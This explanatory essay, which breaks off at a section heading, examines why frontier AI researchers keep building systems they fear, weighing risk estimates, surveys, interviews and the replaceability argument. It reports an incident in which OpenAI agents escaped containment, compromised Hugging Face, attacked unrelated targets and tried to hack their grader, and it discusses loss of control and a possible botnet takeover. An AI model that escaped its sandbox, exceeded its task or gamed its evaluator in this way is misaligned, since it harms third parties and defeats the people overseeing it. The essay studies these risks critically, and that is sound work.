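# Complicity, rationalisation and gradual accommodation among researchers who build AI systems they fear

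## Do the people building frontier AI fear it?

Many of the people who build the most capable AI systems say that such systems could cause a catastrophe, yet they keep building them. According to *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), AI companies have now begun to pursue systems that design their own successors, while many of the people involved ask whether humanity should start this process at all. It helps to know whether the fear is real and how common it is before asking how people live with building what they fear.

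Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some of their researchers do capabilities research, which makes the systems more powerful. Others work on alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. The two jobs overlap, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product.

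Many lab employees describe a race dynamic in which each developer goes faster than it thinks safe because it expects rivals not to slow down. More than a thousand of them endorsed a version of this view by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

### What there is to be afraid of

The most dramatic of the feared harms is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that nobody meant it to have and people can no longer correct it or switch it off. Many of the recent warnings concern one route to this, recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which builds a better one still, until the result is superintelligence (AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task). A small, recoverable loss of control has already happened. According to Axios' *Labs are begging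 for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development.

People with bad aims can misuse a capable AI system even when it does what it is told. MIT Sloan's summary of a study that polled 272 international experts lists hacking, designing bioweapons and using autonomous weapons as examples. The experts rated the catastrophic risks of AI far above the levels society usually tolerates.

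Mass job loss is different again, because it could result from the product working as intended, without anyone meaning harm. A researcher may therefore expect mass unemployment and think extinction far-fetched, or the reverse, so "they fear what they are building" can describe quite different fears.

Suppose an engineer helps to train a model that she thinks has a one in ten chance of ending in disaster. She is *complicit* if she shares moral responsibility for a wrong that she contributes to but does not commit alone. She is engaged in *rationalisation* if she accepts a justification because it makes her choice bearable, whatever the evidence for it. *Gradual accommodation* means that her standards shift as she adjusts to a series of small changes that she would have refused if they had come all at once. She could be complicit even if her reasoning is sound, and she could rationalise work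 that turns out to harm nobody.

### Staff who have said so under their own names

Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic. In September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning, Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was above 10% within the next decade. In the post, quoted in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

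Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread in a personal capacity. Nolan (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He also said that researchers have no reliable way to align these systems, only methods that nudge them towards better behaviour.

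Hubinger's 10% is a degree of belief. Unlike an insurer's figure for house fires, it is not based on a record of past cases, so nobody can check it against one. It is good evidence of what Hubinger thinks, which is what matters here, but much weaker evidence of what will happen.

If Marks is right that worry increases with seniority, the fear does not come from ignorance of the technology, and the people with the most power to change course are the most worried. But Marks gave no count to support this observation, and several things could produce the pattern. Senior people may see unreleased results, or may have had longer to think. Anthropic has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety, so its longest-serving staff may include many who joined because they were already worried.

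Other insiders have offered figures too, though they are estimates of different things. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* included one from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who called his number "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, published his in an essay (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) include a reported estimate by Marcus Williams of OpenAI, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes an older one by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

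| Who | Estimate | Of what | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | human extinction | no date given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | human extinction | within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
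| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization" | no date given |

Amodei's figure covers disasters that leave most people alive, and Williams's depends on governments and companies doing nothing, so an average of the column would mean very little.

Some people are frightened but do not put a number on the risk. In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction but found the current pace "frankly terrifying". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

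All of these people volunteered their views. Their statements show that serious fear exists inside the labs, including among people whose job is to prevent what they fear. Anna Wang of Anthropic, formerly of Google DeepMind, went further and called the fear "a common sentiment amongst my peers". That may be true, but people choose their peers, and someone who posts about extinction risk probably knows many others who worry about it.

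### What the surveys measured

A survey is the obvious way to avoid relying on volunteers. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that asked machine-learning researchers nearly identical questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). These polls are now out of date, though people still quote them as if they were current.

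In 2022 the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. When asked about such an outcome happening through loss of control, the typical answer was 10%. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. The more vivid wording seems to have led respondents to give a higher number, which is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures.

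For the much larger 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues gathered predictions from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In one version of the question, they asked how likely it was that AI advances would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on how the question was framed, between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction (cited in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*, 2025).

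Hubinger's estimate covers only ten years, while the survey question had no deadline. His figure is still twice the survey's median, so he is a good deal more worried than the typical respondent of 2023. News reports have tended to present the two numbers side by side as though they were comparable.

The people who answered the survey may also be unrepresentative. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". His refusal removed one sceptic from the sample. Grace and colleagues tested for participation bias, but such tests can only compare traits that researchers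 also know for the people who didn't take part, and nobody knows how worried those people were.

Self-selection can shift survey answers a great deal. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, attendees answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Their median answer fell in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. The surveys also differed in other ways, including the date and the format of the answers. Still, anyone who reads that "half the room" expects disaster should ask why those people were in the room.

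The biggest limitation for this question is that AI Impacts chose people by where they had published, not by where they worked. The medians mostly reflect the views of academics and industry researchers outside the frontier labs, and they cannot show what the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic believe.

A University College London survey appears to point the other way. The team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation answers that the survey "suggests not". The team complained, Tech Brew (2025) reports, that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" drown out a wide range of views among AI researchers.

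The UCL finding conflicts with the AI Impacts result less than it seems to. A person can put 5% on human extinction and still name disinformation as the greatest worry, because disinformation is already here. People tend to answer an open question with whatever is uppermost in their minds, whereas people asked for a probability will give one even if they had never formed an estimate before. If anything, the UCL result suggests that many researchers who would put 5% on extinction don't often think about it.

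Opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. But people can favour this because they worry about jobs or concentrated power, without expecting anyone to die.

### What lab staff say in private

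Interviews reach fewer people but can get accounts from inside the labs. The earliest large set came from Gladstone AI, a company that wrote a report for the US State Department in March 2024 after speaking to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes what the employees said on condition that neither they nor their employers be named. One worried that their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain an artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most tasks at least as well as a person), which it expected to build soon. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, described a common theme among people at the frontier as "a bit of a Russian roulette game", in which they pull the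 trigger, nothing happens, and they pull it again.

His co-author Jeremie Harris said that the people who tracked the risks most closely were often the most concerned, which is close to what Marks wrote two and a half years later. But Jeremie Harris also called the project a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organisations were on a safe path, so it would have heard mostly from people with doubts. The published extracts show that some lab staff were alarmed in private well before it became common to say so in public, but they don't show what proportion of staff felt this way.

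For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Some were from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and others were from universities. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that this automation would set off explosive growth.

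That divide may exist because lab researchers see things that academics do not, such as unreleased models and how much of the daily work AI already does. Or perhaps people who believe in explosive growth go to work at frontier labs, where colleagues who share the belief reinforce it. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, but 25 interviews cannot separate them. The sample is also too small to show what share of researchers at any one lab agree.

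The journalist Jasmine Sun has approached the question more like an anthropologist. In an interview recorded in June 2026, she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she sits down with individual researchers from frontier labs, some of them friends and others strangers, and asks about their broad views of AI for an hour, off the record. One of her questions is what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old with average marks, from an unremarkable part of America, who does not think much about AI.

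Almost everyone Sun spoke to had no idea what to say. They told her that it was a scary time and that they did not expect many jobs to be left for such a person. Libertarians and leftists both said this, as did people who disagreed with one another about AI. Sun describes a "quiet consensus" among the people she knows in the industry, the vast majority of whom expect mass job displacement within a few years, whatever they think will happen afterwards.

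Her method has obvious weaknesses, since she chose the researchers herself, partly from her own circle, has given no tally, and has notes that nobody else can check. It also has an advantage over the surveys, because a question about a teenager doesn't mention catastrophe and so doesn't lead people towards a gloomy answer, and people speaking off the record have little to gain from sounding alarmed. There is therefore fairly good evidence that people inside the labs widely share an expectation about jobs, but the evidence on extinction is patchier and comes mainly from people who chose to speak.

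### Is the fear marketing?

Many people think the fear is a sales pitch. On this view, a company that warns that its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is immensely powerful. Sun says that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether it isn't "just marketing". There was more reason for suspicion in September 2026 because, as Nolan pointed out, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public, Anthropic at a valuation that might approach two trillion dollars.

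Staff have answered this directly. Coxon wrote that the warning was not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private but tone it down for the press. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo's writers reasonably asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once the shares were worth billions. Thomas risks nothing by making an offer that nobody can take up, so it is weak evidence on its own.

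Better evidence on whether the fear is a sales pitch comes from who expresses it and where. A sales pitch should be loudest in public, come from people with something to sell, and flatter the company. Gladstone's interviewees spoke anonymously and complained about their own employers. Sun's spoke off the record. Many of the academics who answered the AI Impacts survey had no frontier model to promote, and a large minority of them still gave double-digit probabilities. Hubinger said publicly that his employer had no plan for the central safety problem of its own product, which was unlikely to help sell it. Expressing the fear can also hurt a person's standing. Sun describes "doomer", the industry's word for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, as the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley, although she thinks technical safety researchers suffer less from it than others.

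The staff on record here appear to be sincere in their fear, contrary to the claim that they are pretending. Their employers may still benefit from it. A company can profit from its researchers' real alarm, and its communications department can choose which warnings to publicise.

Other critics accept that the fear is sincere but think it is directed at the wrong thing. In *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating*, Landymore relays a report by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, who heard much at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, about hypothetical superhuman systems and little about fake videos or the mental health of chatbot users. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint from the stage there. In *Will AI really lead to human extinction?*, Kohout (2026), who has built AI systems herself, traces the industry's contradictions to ideologies that pervade the tech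 world. These criticisms concern whether the fear is well founded, but a person who works every day on something she believes could kill everyone has the same problem with her conscience even if she is mistaken.

### The afraid, the unworried and those who have not thought about it

Researchers differ in whether they fear the AI they build. Hubinger, Marks and Wolfe say openly that they are afraid, while Gladstone's interviewees admitted their fear only in private. People like them face a tension between what they believe and the work they do.

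Others are unworried. Some think the danger is small, and half of those who answered the 2023 question put it at 5% or less. A few expect roughly what the worried expect but do not mind. Sun recalls an influential figure at a conference whose concern about the far future was "what if the monkeys are still running the show", meaning humans. He thought superintelligent AIs would deserve the future more. Sun does not believe this view is common in the labs. Someone who holds it has no fear to explain away, so even if his position is wrong, he is not deceiving himself about the risk.

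Some staff have not thought about the risk much. Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while staff at Anthropic understood the risks well. That is one man's judgement as he was leaving, and it cannot be true of everyone at OpenAI, since Wolfe works there and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But surveys are almost bound to miss the people he describes. An engineer who has spent three years making training runs faster, if asked for the probability of human extinction, will probably write down a number, perhaps a round one like 5%. That answer looks the same as one from somebody who has worried about the question for a decade. An outsider would learn more about the size of each group from an anonymous poll of one lab's entire staff, with "I have not really thought about it"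 among the answers, than from another few thousand probabilities from the field at large.

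## What reasons do they give for building it anyway?

Jasmine Sun told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, that she probably would not build something she thought very likely to displace millions of jobs and perhaps 10% likely to kill everybody. So she asks researchers at frontier labs why they do it, and whether it feels dissonant. The most common answer she hears is that the harms are real but the world after them will be better than ever. Many also think the technology is coming whatever they do, and that they might as well own a share of it.

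Company leaders give some of the same reasons in public and add others about influence and geopolitics. The fullest recent statement is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why he has worked on AI for twelve years and why he now wants the industry to slow down.

### Cures and growth

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. The researchers Sun interviewed also talked about immortality, very cheap goods, and a life of leisure on a universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone).

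Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out great if everyone does their job. According to Sun, members of the public ask, "Where is the cancer cure?" She says that universal basic income, another promised benefit, is extremely unpopular with the public because most Americans want to work.

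Benefits as large as Amodei hopes for would be a reason to build AI at some point, but he needs a further reason to build it soon. The obvious one is that people are dying in the meantime, about 60 million a year out of a world population of roughly eight billion. If AI would prevent every one of those deaths, which nobody promises, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. Lowering the chance of human extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. On these numbers, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least three-quarters of a percentage point. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand can reasonably say that no delay could lower it that much, but this is much harder to say for someone who puts it at 10% or more. Amodei himself now writes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the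 risk".

Drug approval weakens the case for hurry a little further, because some of the wait for cures doesn't depend on how capable the models are. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei notes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and that AI will overload the system unless governments reform it.

### The race to the top

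Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "middle way". He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of the benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic set out to build carefully, succeed commercially and get AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Rivals can also adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes.

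At least one case seems to fit. On the day the September essay came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Manton Reece, who quoted the promise on his blog, wrote that the two men "don't agree on very much".

But a company has to stay near the front of the field to get rivals to copy its safety practices, and that means building more of what it calls dangerous. Amodei concedes that although the strategy works better for the leading company, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Dubach adds in *Two Anthropics* that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for revenue and contracts. Dubach also questions how much copying has happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety frameworks (published policies on which dangers a company will test for and what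 it will do if it finds them) that resemble Anthropic's, but large labs under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents anyway.

Altman's promise is better evidence of influence than the frameworks, because he named the practice and made the promise the same day. Still, a company gives up little by hosting evaluators compared with slowing down, and even less by making a promise. The promise doesn't show that Anthropic can lead a rival to give up anything significant.

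A leading lab may also influence governments. Amodei says that for years it was hard to convince most policymakers that AI needed more than a hands-off approach. Many became more open to acting after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity. This success is awkward because Anthropic got their attention by building a model with dangerous abilities.

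### Why not pause in 2023?

In 2023 an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. The models could not act coherently as agents and were capable of little deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria", and calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

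This is a version of a familiar argument for working at a frontier lab, that safety research needs the most capable models. It is partly right, since nobody can study deception in a system that can't deceive. But the argument could justify building stronger models indefinitely. Researchers will always have more to learn from the next model than from the current one, so a researcher in 2029 could dismiss a pause in 2026 on the same grounds. Amodei avoids this problem by saying that current models are informative enough to make extra time useful. The argument then favours slowing down, because researchers can study existing models without training stronger ones. They also don't have to work for the company that sells a model, if outside evaluators can have the same access.

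A pause in 2023 might also have bought time for governments. Amodei partly answers this point in his June essay, arguing that lawmakers did not yet know what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the worst of them. He says Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. This is a fair defence of not writing detailed rules too early, but it is weaker as a defence of the lost time in general, because countries could have spent three years working out how to verify one another's compliance with an agreement. Amodei still lists such verification as a challenge.

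### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei says he became convinced that the industry must slow down partly because AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. He attributes this mainly to AI systems increasingly helping to build the next generation. He thinks this recursive self-improvement could make the systems advance faster than people's ability to understand and control them, and that developers should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

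The other was the incident in which OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. They did little economic damage. Amodei worries that within 6–12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents.

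Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators to check whether the companies keep their safety commitments. Companies in democracies would then agree, with governments' help, on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. None of these steps involves halting training. In November Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely.

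Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI had taken a similar position a few days earlier. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his statement that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

### Conscience and commerce

Dave Karpf, who writes about the internet and politics, accepts that Amodei means what he says. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that sincerity isn't enough, because Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf put the general point more strongly in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), writing that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned".

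Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. He keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for a job at the company eventually. If they earn the same, the money will come from funders with a deep stake in the company. He compares the evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited the energy company Enron before Enron's fraud came to light. Amodei compares them to supervisors inside banks, but those supervisors have the backing of a government that can impose heavy fines.

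Karpf goes too far when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. In June Amodei called for compulsory third-party testing and for government to have the power to block dangerous models, and in September he asked governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators. He also concedes how much outsiders depend on a company's own account of its risks. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights his line that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

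The commercial objection still applies. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If the plan works as he describes, he will never have to choose between conscience and profit, so his support for it is little evidence of which he would choose. He does say that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead, and the company took further voluntary measures in November. Such cases are evidence against Karpf to the extent that the company lost something by them.

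### "If I don't do it, they're going to do it"

Sun found that the industry has "a pretty broad sense of techno-determinism", the belief that the path of technology is fixed and somebody will build superintelligence. A researcher at Anthropic may worry about what she is building but reason that OpenAI, xAI and Google would carry on without her, and that by taking part she can at least make the product safer.

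Karpf disagrees. "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", he writes, because regulations shape what companies find worthwhile. The AI researcher David Krueger made a more practical case in testimony to Canada's parliament, published on openparliament.ca. He said the builders generally don't believe that stopping is possible, and that they are wrong. Frontier development needs huge numbers of computer chips and the energy to run them, and if nobody could get these, the race would not continue at anything like its current pace.

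Lab staff have a stronger argument if they mean only that their own resignation would change little. One engineer cannot restrict the world's supply of chips, but it doesn't follow that governments can't, and a researcher who assumes it does excuses the whole industry as well as herself. Timing also matters, because even if somebody will eventually build superintelligence, people who help it arrive five years sooner take away five years in which others could have prepared.

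### Keeping it from authoritarian states

The first reason Anthropic gave in a statement on the Paris AI summit was that democracies must lead in AI so that authoritarian countries do not use it "to establish global military dominance". Amodei applies this argument to China in his September essay. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will run the alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Even if those projects avoid disaster, he writes, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows.

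Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks what the lead would be in. One country might have the best model while the other has more robots and more of the factories needed to build drones. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI could escape human control but assuming that equally powerful Chinese systems will obey the state that built them. A large American lead could also be dangerous if Beijing acted, against Taiwan for instance, before the advantage became permanent.

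The contradiction is less complete than Bauschard suggests, because Amodei's warning applies whether or not China keeps control of its AI. But he needs to show that an American project hurrying to stay ahead would be much safer. An American lead also protects democracy only if American institutions can stop the government from abusing AI. In his June essay, Amodei warned that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders and let governments entrench their own power, and he wanted safeguards against this in democracies too.

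A different objection, from a Toda Peace Institute commentary, is that a coalition of democracies cannot govern risks on this scale and that the United Nations should be involved. Amodei's third step partly addresses this, though he warns that some of his steps may be much harder than others.

### Money and the "permanent underclass"

People say less in public about what they personally stand to gain, so the evidence here comes mostly from Sun's private conversations. In *Notes on AI, Labor, and China*, Sun (2026) says she conducted more than 50 interviews for her New York Times essay on the subject, though these included economists and policymakers as well as technical researchers.

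Pay is the simplest of these motives. Karpf mentions eight- and nine-figure salaries for top engineers, and Krueger lists "the desire to make tons of money" among the builders' reasons. In Sun's paraphrase, researchers who think the technology is inevitable often conclude, "I might as well get my bag", meaning take the money.

Some want the money as insurance against falling into the "permanent underclass", a half-joking name for the people who will have nothing to sell once AI can do their work, while those who own shares in AI companies keep their economic power. Sun says most people don't literally believe in it, but she has often talked with young workers who sought a job at an AI lab because they feared it. A friend of hers, a PhD student in computer science at Berkeley, said that about half of her cohort had decided to graduate early to take such jobs and had chosen their dissertation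 topics with that in mind.

This motive doesn't require AI to be good for anybody else. It also removes the apparent tension between the fear and the work, because the more someone fears mass unemployment, the more she wants the shares. Sun objects that most people cannot escape the underclass by getting a job at OpenAI. Each person who takes such a job may also bring the danger slightly closer for everyone else. A researcher could reply that she is entitled to protect her children in a situation she did not create. She is right up to a point, but that is a reason to take the job and has no bearing on whether the work is safe.

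### Curiosity and indifference

There is less evidence about curiosity. Sun gives the example of Luke Nosek, who invested in DeepMind when it had no product or business plan, partly because he thought that inventing artificial general intelligence would be, in her words, "the coolest thing ever". She doesn't estimate how many researchers feel the same way. Probably many enjoy the problems, but few would use that to justify risking a catastrophe.

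Some people are curious about AI but have little interest in what happens to humans. One influential figure told Sun that he was "a lot more interested" in what AIs would do with each other in 1,000 years than in what would happen to humans next year. Others go further and believe that AI should replace humans, a view called successionism. According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent AI-driven extinction as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI system by trial and reward), has said that "we should not resist succession".

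Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is more worried about people who could reach the same conclusion out of kindness. His *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) criticises total utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of pleasure minus suffering. The theory gives no preference to any species. If AIs were sentient, could get far more pleasure than humans from the same resources, and could exist in far greater numbers, the greatest total would come from giving them nearly everything. Hendrycks describes a compromise, from a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which such AIs receive 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. He fears that if utilitarians had to choose between guaranteeing human survival and creating this enormous happiness, they would accept a risk of extinction.

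The reasoning about utilitarianism is sound, but it doesn't show what people in the labs want. Hendrycks relies partly on marriages and a shared house linking Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. He acknowledges that perhaps none of the people he names endorse human extinction. Utilitarians also have strong reasons to fear an AI system that nobody can control, because one that killed everyone and felt nothing would destroy most of the happiness they value.

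Estimates of how many people hold successionist views vary. Sun calls them niche, and "definitely less common" than hope for a better world or determinism. A Wall Street Journal essay, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, also describes a niche position, but one with "influential believers". Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher whom Hendrycks cites, estimates that roughly one in ten people who work in AI would accept the end of humanity because they expect AI to be morally better, and about one in twenty because they expect it to be fitter to survive. If those groups don't overlap, they total 15%, which is more than "niche" suggests. These are one researcher's estimates, though, and people who hold such views have reason to keep quiet. Michael Druggan, who worked at xAI, posted similar views on X and soon afterwards announced that he no longer worked for the company.

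## Is it better to build it than to leave it to a less careful rival?

In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, left Google and said he regretted his life's work. According to Fortune (2023), he told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse": "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He gave Ben Lazarus of The Spectator the same excuse but said he didn't really have regrets. By 2025, in TMTPost's *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, he estimated that without him AI might have come "a week or two" later, and added, "So I don't feel that guilty."

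Hinton is probably right that other people would have done the same work without him, since many researchers worked on neural networks over several decades. But a delay of a week or two seems too short, partly because he also taught younger researchers, among them Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist.

The *replaceability argument* holds that one's refusal changes little because somebody else, perhaps less careful, would do the same work. Hinton used a modest form of it, arguing that his work made almost no difference. AI companies go further and argue that their taking part makes everyone safer. Amodei writes that Anthropic, by operating responsibly, could "reduce the overall risk from AI" below what it would be if the company did not exist.

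### When joining lowers the risk

Suppose a company is deciding whether to start building frontier AI. If it stays out, its rivals build the technology and the risk of catastrophe is r_B. If it joins, it has a chance q of leading the field, and its greater care then brings the risk down to r_A. Otherwise a rival leads and the risk is still r_B. But an extra competitor makes everybody hurry, which adds d to the risk whoever leads. Joining lowers the total risk only if

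**q(r_B − r_A) > d**

The left side is the extra safety the company would bring, multiplied by its chance of being in a position to bring it.

As a made-up example, suppose the risk is 20% if a rival leads and 10% if the careful company leads, and the company has a 30% chance of leading. Its care then lowers the total risk by 3 percentage points. But if its arrival speeds up the race enough to add 4 points, the total risk rises from 20% to 21%, even though the company is twice as safe as its rivals.

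Suppose the company has overestimated its own care, and its true risk is 16%. Its care then lowers the overall risk by only 1.2 points. If d is 2 points, the founders expect to cut the risk from 20% to 19% but raise it to 20.8%. They could easily make this mistake, because people tend to think they are more careful than others, and there is no record of past superintelligences from which to measure r_A.

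Well-informed people disagree enormously about r_A. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the bleakest view, that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it. If so, r_A equals r_B, and joining is a mistake if it speeds up development at all. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. A company can also misjudge its rivals, as the Allied scientists did when they raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which was nowhere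 near completing one.

The formula oversimplifies the problem, because a company can't choose the four quantities separately. Working faster can raise its chance of leading, but also raises d. Cutting precautions can raise that chance too, but it raises r_A, which removes the reason for wanting the company to lead.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes two ways racing adds to the risk. Researchers get less time to study AI systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives, and competition draws people and computing power away from safety research. Tests for dangerous capabilities also lose much of their value if developers will not hold back when a model fails them.

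Amodei has a good reply to part of this. The race to the top, he writes, works by example rather than by finishing a safe system before somebody else finishes a dangerous one, so Anthropic can do some good even when a rival leads. The formula leaves this out, but if the careful company's example lowers its rivals' risk from 20% to 18%, the total risk falls by another 1.4 points, because rivals lead 70% of the time. In the first example, with d at 4 points, that brings the total risk to 19.6%, and joining is worthwhile after all. So the case for Anthropic depends heavily on how much it has changed other companies.

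### When every company thinks it is the careful one

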